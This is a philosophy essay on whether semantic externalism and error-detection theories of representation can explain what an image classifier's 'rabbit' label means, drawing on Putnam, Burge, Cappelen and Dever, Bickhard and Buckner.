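To find out whether training had made "rabbit" the wrong label for a plush toy, the engineer had to look outside the network, at photographs and at what people had recorded about them. Semantic externalism gives such facts a more direct role, because it holds that what a word or thought means depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, the word's history and how other people use it. Not all philosophers accept this view, despite Sarah Sawyer's remark, quoted in the New Statesman (2025), that "We're all externalists now". But the main arguments for it are powerful, and the question here is whether they also work for a program.

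### Water, gold and elms

In *Meaning and Reference*, Hilary Putnam (1973) argued that no notion of meaning satisfies both of two traditional assumptions. The first is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. The extension of "rabbit", for example, is the set of all rabbits.

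Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O. The liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. English speakers there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lived on Earth then, and a man with exactly the same thoughts and feelings lived on Twin Earth. Yet Oscar's word "water" was true of H₂O, and his double's was true of XYZ. If a traveller had handed Oscar a glass of XYZ and he had called it water, he would have been wrong. Putnam reckons that chemists would have needed about fifty years to discover the difference.

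Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, defends this verdict by describing how someone teaches the word. She points to a glass and says "this is water". She does not mean that anything with this look and taste is water. Her explanation comes to something like this:

x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as most of what people around here call "water".

The rule includes the word "most" because the sample could be the wrong liquid. If the glass happened to contain gin, she would not want anyone to accept her explanation. People may need a great deal of science to investigate whether two samples are the "same liquid." The words "around here" explain why two people with the same thoughts can mean different liquids, just as two people who think "I have a headache" are thinking about different heads.

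Putnam applies the same reasoning to the past. Suppose a piece of metal passed every test for gold that Archimedes knew, but modern chemists could easily show that it was something else. Archimedes would have called it gold, and Putnam says he would have been mistaken, because his word was true only of metal with the same hidden structure as normal gold. If an opponent asks who is entitled to say so, Putnam answers that we are, using the best theory we have. He adds that Archimedes could have seen the metal behave oddly, perhaps separating into two metals when it melted, and would then have begun to doubt that it was gold.

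Other people can also do part of the work. Putnam confesses that he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two trees are the same. His word "elm" is still true only of elms, because other speakers can tell the trees apart and he relies on them. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. A man can wear a gold ring and care that it is gold while leaving the test to a jeweller. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, unlike a hammer. (Some words need no crew, and his example is "chair".)

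### Names and a sore thigh

Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names in *Naming and Necessity*. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker. A man who has overheard talk of Richard Feynman in the marketplace can refer to Feynman even if he knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist, which is true of many people. His beliefs about Feynman could even be false. He still refers to Feynman because the chain of speakers leads back to him, provided that each speaker intends to use the name as the previous one did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain.

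In *Individualism and the mental*, Tyler Burge (1979) extended the argument from words to thoughts. He describes a patient with many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The patient also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

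Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, experiences and behaviour, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply the word "arthritis" to various other ailments, including the one in his thigh. In that community the man has no beliefs about arthritis, true or false, because no word he knows, including "arthritis", means that disease. Burge concludes that the contents of the man's thoughts differ between the two cases, although only the people around him have changed.

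On all three accounts, a person can mean rabbits without being able to tell every rabbit from every look-alike. If someone who confuses rabbits with hares says "rabbit" when a hare runs past, he says something false, because his word still means "rabbit". On the simplest causal theory, it would mean "rabbit or hare". So a classifier's inability to separate rabbits from dim hares or visual static is not enough to show that its label is about property S.

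Burge's version also covers words like "lamp" and "toaster", which theories limited to natural kinds left out. His example, "arthritis", is a medical term, but the argument applies to any word that someone can partly misunderstand and that a community uses in a settled way.

### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose a world has no rabbits, but its meadows are full of robots that look exactly like rabbits, and the people there call them "rabbits". For every photograph in an Earth engineer's training set, an engineer in the robot world has one with the same pixel values. Both engineers start with the same random weights, use the same recorded labels and show the pictures in the same order, so the two networks end up with identical weights.

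Someone now gives both networks a new photograph of a live rabbit on Earth. Both compute the same scores and print "rabbit". If the labels mean what the externalist arguments suggest, the first network is right and the second is wrong, because in the second network's world "rabbit" is a word for robots. If the photograph showed a robot and both networks printed "rabbit", the first would be wrong and the second right.

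| Picture | Network trained on rabbits | Network trained on robots |
|---|---|---|
| A live rabbit | right | wrong |
| A robot that looks like a rabbit | wrong | right |

All four labels are right on the appearance reading, since the animal and the robot look the same. They are also right on the pixel reading.

In a similar case, the world stays the same and only people's use of a word differs. American English speakers already call some hares "jackrabbits". Two countries might train identical networks on the same pictures of rabbits, with no hares among them. In one country "rabbit" excludes hares, and in the other everyone, including zoologists, uses it for both animals. If both networks label a hare "rabbit", the label is false in the first country and true in the second.

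Training on identical drawings would also have produced these weights, which counted against the idea that the label's function concerns rabbits. Externalists can accept this but deny that it affects what the label is about. Oscar would have been just the same if he had grown up with XYZ, but his word is still about water because he and his neighbours actually had water. A network whose weights arose by accident, like Swampman, has no such history to make its label about rabbits or robots.

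The twin networks show what externalism implies for classifiers if it applies to them, but not that it applies. Nearly everyone agrees before hearing Putnam's story that Oscar means something by "water", and Putnam asks only what he means. But someone who doubts that a classifier means anything can say that people in the two worlds would read the same printout differently, and that there is nothing more to explain.

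### How an output could inherit a meaning

Cappelen and Dever accept that existing externalist theories do not fit a program such as SmartCredit, their invented credit scorer. Nobody in its history performs a naming ceremony for it, it never points at anything, and it has no intention to use a term as others did. But they think these theories describe how humans happen to do something that other systems could do differently. They propose to keep the theories' general pattern and drop the human details, without making the pattern so vague that any connection with the outside world would count.

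They divide Kripke's account into an event that anchors an expression to something, a chain that transmits the expression, and a speaker who uses it. They suggest that training can anchor a neural network's outputs. A scoring function repeatedly compares the outputs with people's marks of "high risk" or "low risk", and after some indefinite number of rounds, the outputs are about high risk.

The same process would connect a classifier to rabbits. Someone photographs a rabbit, a person who knows the word labels the photograph "rabbit", and training links one of the network's outputs to that label. The output gets its meaning from the animals through the photographs, and from the community through the labeller's use of the word.

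Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer called Pat who marks three people as defaulters by mistake. On one version of their theory, the program's output means the property that all the cases with the same mark in fact share. Since those cases include Pat's three mistakes, the output might mean "high risk, or one of these three people". On another version, the output means the property Pat intended to mark, which is "high risk". Pat may also invent borrowers to enlarge the collection. There is no fact about whether these invented people would have paid, and the program may be learning only whom Pat would consider risky.

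These versions give different answers for the 500 training pictures, 25 of which showed hares. If the label means whatever all 500 animals have in common, it covers hares. If it means what the labellers intended, it covers only rabbits. Under Putnam's rule, the label would apply to any animal of the same species as most of the 500, and the 25 hares would be mistaken samples, like the glass of gin. This rule accounts for the mistakes without relying on what anyone intended for each picture, and it gives a clearer answer than the teleosemantic theories did.

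Putnam's rule works here only if the relevant relation is belonging to the same species. The 475 rabbits also belong to the same family as hares, and they look like plush toys. When Putnam's teacher says "this liquid is water", her word "liquid" and her intentions help settle which kind of sameness she means. Training includes nothing comparable. The loss is the same whether the labellers were sorting by species, family or appearance, as long as they recorded the same labels. So even on Putnam's rule, the people who made the collection have to supply the relation.

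### Choosing the theory that gives us the most knowledge

The scoring function creates a further choice. Suppose a borrower is high risk and the program gives this a probability of only 0.01. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the squared gaps between the probabilities and the correct values:

(1 − 0.01)² + (0 − 0.99)² = 1.9602.

If the probability falls to 0.001, the score rises to about 1.996, an increase of less than 2 per cent. The log-loss score, the same kind of measure as cross-entropy, rises from 2 to 3 in base-10 logarithms, an increase of 50 per cent, so it gives confident mistakes a much heavier penalty.

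Cappelen and Dever suppose that SmartCredit often makes confident mistakes about people who speculate in bitcoin. If its output means the simplest property that reliably gets a good score, that property might be "high risk" under the Brier score but "high risk, or a bitcoin speculator" under the log-loss score. They need a reason to prefer one theory to the other.

Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In his example, Alex believes that he can read people's characters from their faces. He looks at Bea and judges, wrongly, that she has three character traits. By chance, a woman in New Zealand called Ceres has all three. If Alex's word "she" meant Ceres, three of his beliefs would be true and only his belief that she is in front of him would be false. But none of the true ones would be knowledge, because he was guessing. If "she" means Bea, he at least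 knows that she is in front of him. Williamson concludes that we should interpret people so that they come out knowing the most. Cappelen and Dever instead favor the interpretation that gives the interpreters the most knowledge, since they think people interpret AI systems to learn things.

This principle counts against the pixel reading. If the label means "rabbit", a charity that reads it can come to know that a picture contains a rabbit. If it means property S, the charity learns something that perhaps no human can grasp. The principle less clearly favours the object reading over the appearance reading. "It looks like a rabbit" is less informative but true more often, and it is more useful to a toy shop.

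Cappelen and Dever accept this kind of dependence on circumstances. They say that which theory gives a bank more knowledge depends on how many bitcoin speculators apply for loans and whether the bank has a rule against lending to them. If so, a bank could change what its program's output means by changing its lending policy, without changing the weights or the training history, much like the coin machine in Panama. The historical part of their proposal makes the standard independent of the present owner, but the principle they use to fill in the details takes away some of that independence.

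### Why inspecting the weights would not be enough

Cappelen and Dever describe a program that prints "5009 is a prime number" after trying to divide 5,009 by every whole number from 2 to 5,008. Being prime means having no such divisor, so the calculation explains why the output is about prime numbers. They point out that even this explanation assumes that symbols in the code stand for numbers and division. The calculations in a neural network don't similarly explain what its output is about.

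Cappelen and Dever think that the inside of a classifier is the wrong place to look for what its labels mean. They compare looking there to examining the atoms, threads and ink of a dollar bill to find out what makes it valuable, when its value comes from what people do with it. They also observe that people understood one another's words and reasons for thousands of years while knowing nothing about how brains compute.

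The twin networks support the claim better than complexity does. Even an engineer who understood every weight could not tell from the weights whether "rabbit" meant an animal or a robot, because the weights are the same in both cases. She might learn from interpretability research that one part of the network responds to long ears, but not whether those ears belong to animals or robots.

This argument shows less than Cappelen and Dever sometimes suggest. Even if the weights cannot determine the content alone, they may still help determine it. Suppose training goes badly and the network prints "rabbit" for a random tenth of all pictures. It was trained with the same photographs, labels and scoring function as a successful network. Yet it would be strange to say that its outputs are about rabbits, and an engineer could find the failure by studying the network. Cappelen and Dever themselves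 say in one place that internal states may help determine content.

### Deferring to others

Putnam can use "elm" without being able to recognise elms because he is willing to let others correct him. Burge's patient likewise gives up his belief when the doctor corrects him. But a classifier with frozen weights that labels an image of a hare "rabbit" will keep giving that image the same label, even if a zoologist points out the mistake.

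Cappelen and Dever could answer that training can take the place of deference. Each time the output differs from the record, the weights change to bring it closer, which requires no intention. The patient in Burge's example doesn't actually have to be corrected either. Burge remarks that if the man had dropped dead when he first told the doctor of his fear, his belief would still have been about arthritis.

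But the patient was at least disposed to accept correction, because he thought the doctor knew more about the disease than he did. If he later learned that the doctor had been joking, he would probably return to his earlier belief. Training brings the network closer to matching any record, including a joke. It has no way to treat some records as coming from people who know more about rabbits, so the network is more like a person who repeats whatever he last heard than one who is trying to use a word correctly.

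The intention in Kripke's account also separates continuing an old use from starting a new one, as with the aardvark. Cappelen and Dever describe several cases in which it is hard to say which has happened to a program:

- Someone trains a network on duck photographs in Oslo and emails a copy to Austin. The copy has never met a training picture. Is it about ducks?
- Engineers take a network that recognises Pacific black ducks and use a description of eider ducks to adjust its weights, without showing it any eiders. The result labels most pictures of eiders correctly. Is it about eiders?
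- A cancer detector keeps adjusting its categories after training. It may come to detect cancer better than its teachers, find a medically sounder category than cancer, or drift to something useless. When does its output stop being about cancer?

They suspect that many such questions have no answer yet, and that people will settle them by deciding how to talk about these systems. This seems too cautious for the copy in Austin, because a copy shares its original's training history. But it is plausible for the other two cases, where the standard for some outputs would depend on a decision the community has not yet made.

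The same issue arises in the debate over whether a language model's words refer to anything. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that they may, because the training text has a history that leads back to the people and things it mentions. On this view, a model could refer to Feynman as the man in the marketplace does. Their opponents can say that the man belongs to the community of speakers because he intends to speak its language, whereas a model only reproduces patterns in the text. Rabbits directly helped to cause an image classifier's training pictures, which makes the case for reference stronger in one respect than it is for a language model. But unlike a language model, the classifier cannot respond when someone tells it that it has used a word wrongly, and this weakens the case.

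Cappelen and Dever suggest that if experts help to fix what words mean, artificial systems could be among the experts to whom people defer. But even if zoologists came to rely on a classifier to decide which animals were rabbits, its labels would not automatically be true. Jewellers and chemists have been wrong about gold, and on Putnam's view "rabbit" would still be true only of animals of the right kind.

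### The word on the screen and the state behind it

The classifier may have contributed nothing to the meaning of "rabbit" on the screen, even if the word is about rabbits. English speakers gave the word its meaning long before anyone built the network and put the word in its file of class names. A rubber stamp that says "rabbit" likewise prints a word about rabbits without contributing to its meaning.

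The externalist still has an argument if the file is removed. Suppose the network prints only "65". Labellers recorded 65 for photographs of rabbits, and training tied the network's output to those records, so one can argue that the number also stands for rabbits, and that in the robot world it would stand for robots. But the labellers used 65 as a code for "rabbit", so its meaning still seems to come from them.

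A defender can reply that people get their meanings in the same way. Burge's patient did not invent the word "arthritis", and others set the standard that his belief fails to meet, but the belief is still his. *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, stresses that his conclusion concerns what people think and not merely what their words refer to. Putnam said that meanings "just ain't in the head". According to the review, Burge thinks that they are in the head, but that outside facts help determine which meanings they are. Two people with matching brains can therefore have different thoughts because their surroundings differ.

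This helps the classifier only if the state behind the label is enough like a thought. The patient who is mistaken about his thigh has dozens of other beliefs about arthritis, which he uses to decide whether to worry or see a doctor. This is a reason to say that he has the concept and has misapplied it. Cappelen and Dever list the limited range of many AI systems among their differences from people, since an image program may apply only "cat" and "dog", and only to photographs. The classifier draws no conclusion from "rabbit", and it would work the same way if its makers thought that rabbits were plants.

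Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ask whether language models are more like libraries or like librarians. A library's books get all their meaning from their authors. Lederman and Mahowald find that the library view has difficulty with cases where a model seems to coin a new name for something, because no author has used that name before. An ordinary image classifier doesn't raise this difficulty because it chooses its labels from a list that people wrote, so the library view fits it well.

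### Shadows and cracks

Perception might avoid these problems, because seeing something does not require a word or a willingness to defer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge's general thesis is that the nature of most mental states that represent things, including perceptions, depends partly on things outside the individual's body. He used it against the assumption that psychologists can say what a state represents by studying the individual alone. Egan takes up this dispute in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*.

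Burge's main perceptual example concerns marks too small to affect anyone's survival. A woman often sees tiny shadows on a surface, which put her visual system into a certain state. Occasionally a crack of the same size and shape causes the same state, and Burge says that she then misperceives the crack as a shadow. In an imagined world where such shadows never occur and cracks regularly cause the state, a woman with the same brain correctly sees the crack as a crack. The example doesn't depend on either woman saying anything or on how anyone else uses a word.

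If this is right, a state inside the network could be about rabbits in one world and robots in the other without getting its content from a label. The argument would also avoid the objection that classifiers do not defer to anyone.

Gabriel Segal replied that we have no reason to give the two women's states different contents. The same marks affect both women in the same way, and both then do the same things. A simpler account is that each state represents something that cracks and shadows have in common, roughly a thin dark mark. He called such things "crackdows". On this account, neither woman makes a mistake when she sees the crack.

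On Segal's reply, the twin networks' matching states share one content, "something that looks like a rabbit", which is true of both animals and robots. Under this appearance reading, the label given to an empty meadow is still a mistake.

However, Segal's reply needs a limit on how broad the content can be. The network responds in the same way to a rabbit and to some patterns of static. If its state represents whatever it cannot tell apart, the content broadens to property S and no response counts as a mistake. Segal's "crackdow" avoids this because thin dark marks are a real feature of surfaces, and seeing them explains how vision succeeds in ordinary surroundings. A defender of the appearance reading can likewise limit the content to a look that things have in front of cameras. But this limit depends on a fact about the environment, which is what Burge said we need.

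Segal's reply is stronger for a classifier than for a person. People can find out whether a mark is a crack by touching it or moving the lamp, and they expect different things from cracks and shadows. Both facts support the idea that one of their states is about cracks in particular. A classifier gets a single array and can do nothing to find out more. If no later step in the network depends on whether the pictured thing was alive, a theorist gains little by saying that the network's state represents a living animal.

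Extending the reply to everyone has consequences that are hard to accept. Oscar's word "water" would be true of XYZ, and Archimedes would have been right to call the strange metal gold. A theorist can avoid this by accepting Segal's account of simple visual states and keeping Putnam's account of words. The classifier's internal state would then be about an appearance, while the word that people attached to it would still be about an animal.

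### A lookup table

If history can give an output its meaning, even the outputs of very simple devices may have meaning. Suppose an engineer stores 50,000 training pictures in a table and gives each row a random label. A program compares each random label with the picture's recorded label and corrects it if they differ. When the program later receives one of those exact pictures, it prints the label in that row. For any other picture, it prints nothing.

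This table is connected to rabbits in the same way as the classifier, through the same photographs and labellers. A scoring function even rewarded it for matching the labellers' records. If anchoring requires nothing more, the entry "rabbit" is about rabbits, and we have as much reason to attribute content to the table as to the network.

One reply is to require that the system label new pictures well. This table fails that requirement, but the engineer could make it print the label of the stored picture closest to each new one. The table would then label some new pictures of rabbits correctly, and it would differ from the network only in degree.

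Cappelen and Dever suggest a different approach when they discuss pocket calculators. They say we take talk of meaning more seriously for people because it helps us understand their complicated behaviour, whereas a calculator's circuits explain all we want to know about it. They think advanced AI systems are more like people in this respect. That may be true of a system that plans, answers questions and acts on the answers, but it is much less clear for a program that only prints one of a hundred words.

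The remaining reply is to accept that lookup tables and classifiers both have outputs about rabbits that can be false, and that this is nothing out of the ordinary. A field guide's caption about rabbits is false if the printer has put it under a picture of a hare, though nobody supposes that the book sees anything. I take this to be the most natural position for an externalist, but it implies that the classifier has no more of a perspective than the book does.

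### How much of this is the classifier's own

Externalism does best on independence, the demand that the standard not depend on what observers want. If the charity sells its classifier to the toy shop, the sale doesn't change the training photographs or the labellers' words. A purely historical theory therefore still counts "rabbit" as false of a plush toy, even if the shop is happy with that label. The shop can give the word a new meaning, as someone can name an aardvark Napoleon, but it cannot change what the old outputs were about.

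This is independence from the present owner, not from people in general. Labellers had to choose which kind of sameness counts, and on Cappelen and Dever's full proposal the interests of later interpreters count too. A human speaker also depends on other people for the meaning of "arthritis" or "elm", but she takes part in the practice that sets the standard. She uses the word for her own purposes, accepts some corrections and disputes others, and may one day correct the experts. A classifier that only prints labels is subject to the standard but doesn't take part in this way.

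On an externalist view, a classifier's label could be false by a standard fixed by the classifier's history, even if no process inside the classifier registered the error. Oscar was wrong about the traveller's glass even though he could not have discovered in 1750 that it held XYZ. Burge's patient learned of his mistake from someone else.

The arguments do not settle whether meaning something requires experience. Oscar and his double have the same experiences but mean different liquids, so experience does not determine which liquid each man means. But both men have experiences, so the example leaves open whether something with none could mean either liquid.

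## Errors that the system itself can detect

On Putnam's view, Oscar could be wrong about the traveller's glass without being able to find out. The philosopher Mark Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, holds instead that a state represents something for a system only if the system itself could find out that the state is in error. He calls this condition system-detectable error. When a classifier labels a hare "rabbit", a zoologist can detect the error. On Bickhard's view, that makes the label a representation for the zoologist, but not for the classifier.

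### The case against an outside judge

Bickhard argues that if nothing could count as wrong for a system, nothing could count as right for it either, and truth would matter only to observers. He adds that a system that can't detect its errors can't use them to guide its actions or to learn. In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2009) asks only that a system detect its errors "fallibly and occasionally".

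He thinks that theories based on a correspondence between states and things cannot meet even this demand. On Fodor's theory, the horse state is false of a cow at night because cows would not trigger it if horses didn't. To discover her mistake this way, the woman would have to know how the causes of her state depend on one another. On the theories that appeal to history, a frog would have to know what had helped its ancestors survive. It would also have to compare what its state should be about with what is really there, which it can learn only through its own states. Gładziejewski's *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too* describes the resulting regress, in which checking one representation requires a second, checking the second requires a third, and so on.

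The charge seems too strong. Correspondence theories don't explain how people detect errors, but they don't rule detection out, because people can discover that a thought is false without knowing what gives it its content. The woman who took a garden ornament for a rabbit can find out she was wrong by touching it and feeling stone, even if she knows nothing of Fodor's theory. Her sense of touch might also mislead her, but Bickhard can't object on that ground, because he allows detection to be fallible.

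Another of Bickhard's arguments against Fodor works better. A signalling molecule attaches to the surface of a cell and sets off activity inside it. A poison with a similar shape sets off the same activity, but only because the cell responds to the signalling molecule. This is the asymmetric dependence that Fodor's theory requires, yet the cell seems only to have malfunctioned, not to have misrepresented anything. The static that a classifier labels "rabbit" could be like the poison.

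### Expectations that can fail

Bickhard's alternative starts with how an animal chooses what to do. A frog that sees both a fly and the shadow of a hawk can flick its tongue or jump into the water. Something inside the frog has to indicate which actions are available and what internal state each should lead to, such as the state that normally follows swallowing. If the frog flicks its tongue and that state doesn't follow, the mismatch is inside the frog itself and can affect what it does next.

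The frog expects an internal outcome, so it can check for that outcome without a second representation of the world. The flick will succeed only if the surroundings are suitable, and Bickhard counts the presupposition that they are suitable as the state's implicit content. The frog therefore represents the possibility of flicking and eating, not the fly. It can detect that a lead pellet was a mistake only if it anticipates an outcome that the pellet doesn't produce. A pellet might produce the state that follows swallowing, but not the one that follows digesting food.

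More complex expectations could together represent an object. A child can look at a toy block, pick it up, drop it or chew it, and can learn from each action that the others are possible. These possibilities remain when the child moves the block or puts it in a toy box, but not when someone burns it. Bickhard suggests that the most basic representation of an object is a stable web of such expectations.

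He also needs an account of function that doesn't depend on history, since a system cannot inspect its own past. He proposes that a process serves a function when it helps the system it belongs to continue, as a flame's heat keeps it burning. If a lion popped into existence, its heart would serve a function at once. The same reasoning would apply to Swampman, but it gives little basis for assigning functions to a classifier's labels, which help the classifier continue only if its owners like them enough to keep it running.

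Bickhard says that trained networks sort their inputs, and that an interactive system needs such sorting to set up its expectations. But he denies that sorting is representing, because a network doesn't treat its inputs as coming from anything. So a classifier could be a useful part of a robot that represents rabbits, even though the classifier itself doesn't represent them.

Gładziejewski objects that the success or failure of actions is not enough for representation. If a tongue flick succeeds only when there is food, we can say so without adding that a state inside the frog represents food. He also gives a counterexample from Randall Beer's work on a simulated creature, which evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Beer found no internal state that regularly occurred with either shape, and concluded that the creature had no representations. But patterns of activity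 in its network compete until one leads it to catch or avoid the object, and Gładziejewski argues that these patterns meet Bickhard's conditions for representation.

Bickhard could reply that he also requires an internal indication of how the action should turn out. Nothing in Gładziejewski's description suggests that the creature has one, so a missed circle would not conflict with anything inside it. The more general objection is harder to answer. If a robot approaches a plush rabbit expecting it to run away and the toy stays put, the robot's expectation has failed, but it doesn't follow that the robot had represented the toy as a living animal. Gładziejewski concludes that a representation must both guide action and correspond to what it represents.

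### When a discrepancy concerns accuracy

Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, also connect representation with the detection of error, but they don't count every discrepancy as a detected error. Their example is the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. When the engine runs too fast, weights on spinning arms rise and close a valve. If the belt that drives the governor slips, the weights spin too slowly and the valve opens too far. The governor corrects the engine's speed but cannot check its own measurement of that speed.

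A more advanced controller might have two independent speed indicators. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the controller can respond to the disagreement. Bielecka and Miłkowski count such a response as sensitivity to accuracy. *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, a chapter on the same approach, calls the method coherence checking and combines it with a teleosemantic theory of content, which can explain why both indicators are about speed.

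Bielecka and Miłkowski think we need misrepresentation to explain why sensible people fail. For example, a student waits for a bus that she remembers coming at 9:05, not knowing that the company cancelled it the day before. If she had no false belief, her behaviour would look irrational. They make the same argument about a dog that looks for a bone its owner has taken away, so the belief need not involve language. They infer from experiments that processes outside awareness can also correct misrepresentations. In these experiments, people learned to hold back an action in response to signals that experimenters had masked so that nobody noticed them.

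Coherence can mislead. Two thermometers in the same patch of sunlight will give matching readings that are too high. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* (2020), a commentary on a book by Bielecka, discusses cases from cognitive science in which the drive for coherence regularly produces misrepresentations, though it argues that they are less damaging to the approach than they appear.

### A theory that looks forward

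Buckner uses error correction to explain a state's content. He looks for that content in what the state is coming to indicate as learning continues, whereas Dretske looked for it in what the state had indicated while the animal was learning.

Suppose an internal state N currently responds to a set of features F in an environment E. On Buckner's theory, the content of N is the property F⁺ that properly functioning error-correction learning is systematically likely to make N indicate better, if N is revised at all in E.

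He illustrates this with Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The model is a neural network that predicts its next input from its present one. It measures how far each prediction is from the input that arrives, and changes its weights to make similar errors less likely. Its middle layer has fewer units than its input, so it can't store every situation separately. It saves space by giving similar internal patterns to situations that lead to the same results. When two situations lead to different results, learning makes their patterns less similar.

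The psychologist William James described a case of this second process. Claret and Burgundy tasted almost the same to him at first, but slight differences between them predicted which name was on the label. With practice he noticed those differences more, until he could tell the wines apart.

### The plastic duck

Imagine a system that has learned about ducks from their shape, their feathers, their quacking and the way they float. It sees a plastic decoy on a pond, and its duck state becomes active. Because of what it has learned, it predicts feathers with a probability of 0.9, quacking with 0.9 and floating with 0.95. The decoy floats, but it has no feathers and makes no sound. If we write 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the sum of the squared prediction errors is

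(0.9 − 0)² + (0.9 − 0)² + (0.95 − 1)² = 1.6225.

For a real duck with all three features, the sum would be only 0.0225. The large error leads the system to revise its duck state, perhaps by giving quacking more weight and shape less. Nobody has told the system that the object was a decoy, or which revision to make.

This revision could be a bad one. If the system now ignores silent ducks, it will fail to predict their feathers and may fail to predict later quacking. These new errors lead to more revisions. Changes that reduce error tend to last, and in this pond the state should settle on ducks, because ducks are what make feathers, quacking and a certain shape occur together. Buckner compares such a stable result to a basin, because once a state is close enough, further revisions will probably take it towards the bottom.

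If the state was already on course to pick out ducks when the system met the decoy, then it already meant "duck" and was false of the decoy. This holds even if the system hadn't finished learning and had never been able to tell ducks from decoys. Buckner gives a similar example of his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, but she would very probably learn to separate them, so he says that her word already expressed the idea of a cat and that she had made a mistake.

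A reviewer asked why her idea should not develop into an idea of tigers instead. Buckner replies that it depends on which revision is overwhelmingly more likely. He allows that an idea may lie midway between two stable results, in which case learning may split it in two.

### Three objections to the theory

The theory can look circular because it defines content by the correction of errors, while an error seems to be a failure to match the content. Buckner answers that the system can compute a prediction error without access to the final content. It compares the quacking it predicted with the silence it registered, and these inputs already have simpler contents from evolution or basic learning. This removes the circularity, but the theory then depends on some other account of what the simpler states are about.

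Buckner argues that a future result does not have to cause the present error signal, because the signal depends only on present predictions and present inputs. The state's tendency to develop in a certain direction is also a present fact, much as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

The third worry is that any revision the system makes would count as correct. Buckner denies this because a bad revision leads to more prediction errors and is unlikely to last. Which revisions last depends on the environment as well as on the system.

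Because of that dependence on the environment, identical copies of a system that keeps learning can have different contents. Suppose the charity has one copy and the toy shop has another. In the charity's meadow, the "rabbit" state is likely to become a better indicator of live rabbits, while in the shop it may become a better indicator of plush ones. If both results are likely enough, the copies' contents differ from the day they arrive, before either has learned anything new. The owners' wishes don't fix these contents directly, but the owners influence them by deciding where the systems go. The definition also requires learning to be "properly functioning", so Buckner still needs an account of what learning is for.

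According to Buckner's theory, if a frog would go on snapping at pellets forever, whatever evidence it received, its state has no forward-looking content, though it may have a simpler kind. Buckner sums up the rule as "fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents". This rule is stricter than that of Bielecka and Miłkowski, who require a system to detect an error but not to become less likely to repeat it.

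### Four kinds of system

The table applies these ideas to four systems. Its last column gives the result that Buckner's theory seems to imply.

| System | What it can check its output against | What a mismatch can change | Forward-looking content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Classifier learning from human labels | The recorded label | Its weights | Not explained, because people supply the answers |
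| Self-supervised predictor that is still learning | The input it tried to predict | Its weights | Possible |
| System that can look again or act | A new view, or the result of an action | Its answer, and its weights if it is still learning | Possible if it keeps learning |

A frozen classifier computes a label and does nothing more. Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that many trained networks don't detect discrepancies at all once they are in use, because nothing in them changes. The frog, by contrast, might register that it had caught nothing.

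Training on human labels corrects errors, but Buckner sets this kind of learning aside because a programmer or other outside judge has already done "the very semantic work that needs explaining".

Buckner's contrast is less sharp than it looks, because James also learned from labels that other people had written. One could also give a network the recorded labels as one more input to predict, so that no separate judge would mark its answers. But James could treat a label as evidence that might be wrong, which a standard training program can't do. If a bottle marked "Burgundy" tasted exactly like claret, he could suspect that the wine merchant had mislabeled it.

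In self-supervised learning, the error signal comes from the input itself. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned mainly from unlabelled video. The training program hid parts of each clip, and the network predicted how it would encode the missing parts. If a network of this kind treats a plush toy like a live rabbit, it may predict movement that doesn't occur, and training will then discourage it from treating the two alike. This case is similar to the plastic duck. Gładziejewski argues similarly in *Predictive coding and representationalism* that if the brain works by predicting its own input, it contains models that guide action and make it possible to detect representational errors.

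Most such networks stop learning when engineers put them to use, which is a problem for Buckner's theory. If an engineer switches off learning every night, it would be odd for the network's states to lose their content until morning. Buckner could say that the network keeps its capacity to learn, as a sleeping person does. But if the engineer freezes the weights for good, the network seems to be in the same position as the frog, however much it learned earlier.

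Systems that can act come closest to what Bickhard had in mind. A version of V-JEPA 2, further trained on recordings of robot arms, predicts the results of possible movements, chooses one, and plans again from a new camera picture after the arm has moved. OpenAI's o3, also from 2025, can crop, rotate or enlarge a picture while working out an answer. It might first label a shape in the grass a rabbit, then enlarge that area, detect a seam along the shape's back and answer "toy". Coding assistants of the same period run the code they write and use the error messages to correct it.

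These systems can change an answer or a plan while their weights stay the same. When o3 drops the label "rabbit" because of the seam, it seems to detect an error in Bielecka and Miłkowski's sense, since a conflict between two results changes what the system does next. This does not meet Buckner's condition, because unless the model keeps some record of this toy, it will be just as likely to make the same mistake with the next one. The second look also uses the same network as the first, so the two results are not fully independent. A heat-sensitive camera would be a better check, because a live rabbit is warm and a toy usually isn't.

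Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent. By that measure, a tool-using system that looks for conflicts among its results is more like an agent than a classifier is, even if both contain the same vision network.

### Low confidence and alarms

An ordinary classifier gives a probability with each label, but treating a low probability as a sign of error can reject correct labels and miss wrong ones. If the classifier's owner had it print "unsure" whenever the highest probability was below 0.8, the picture with a probability of 0.705 for "rabbit" would get no label, even if it showed a rabbit. The altered panda would still get the label "gibbon", because the network gave that label a probability of 0.993.

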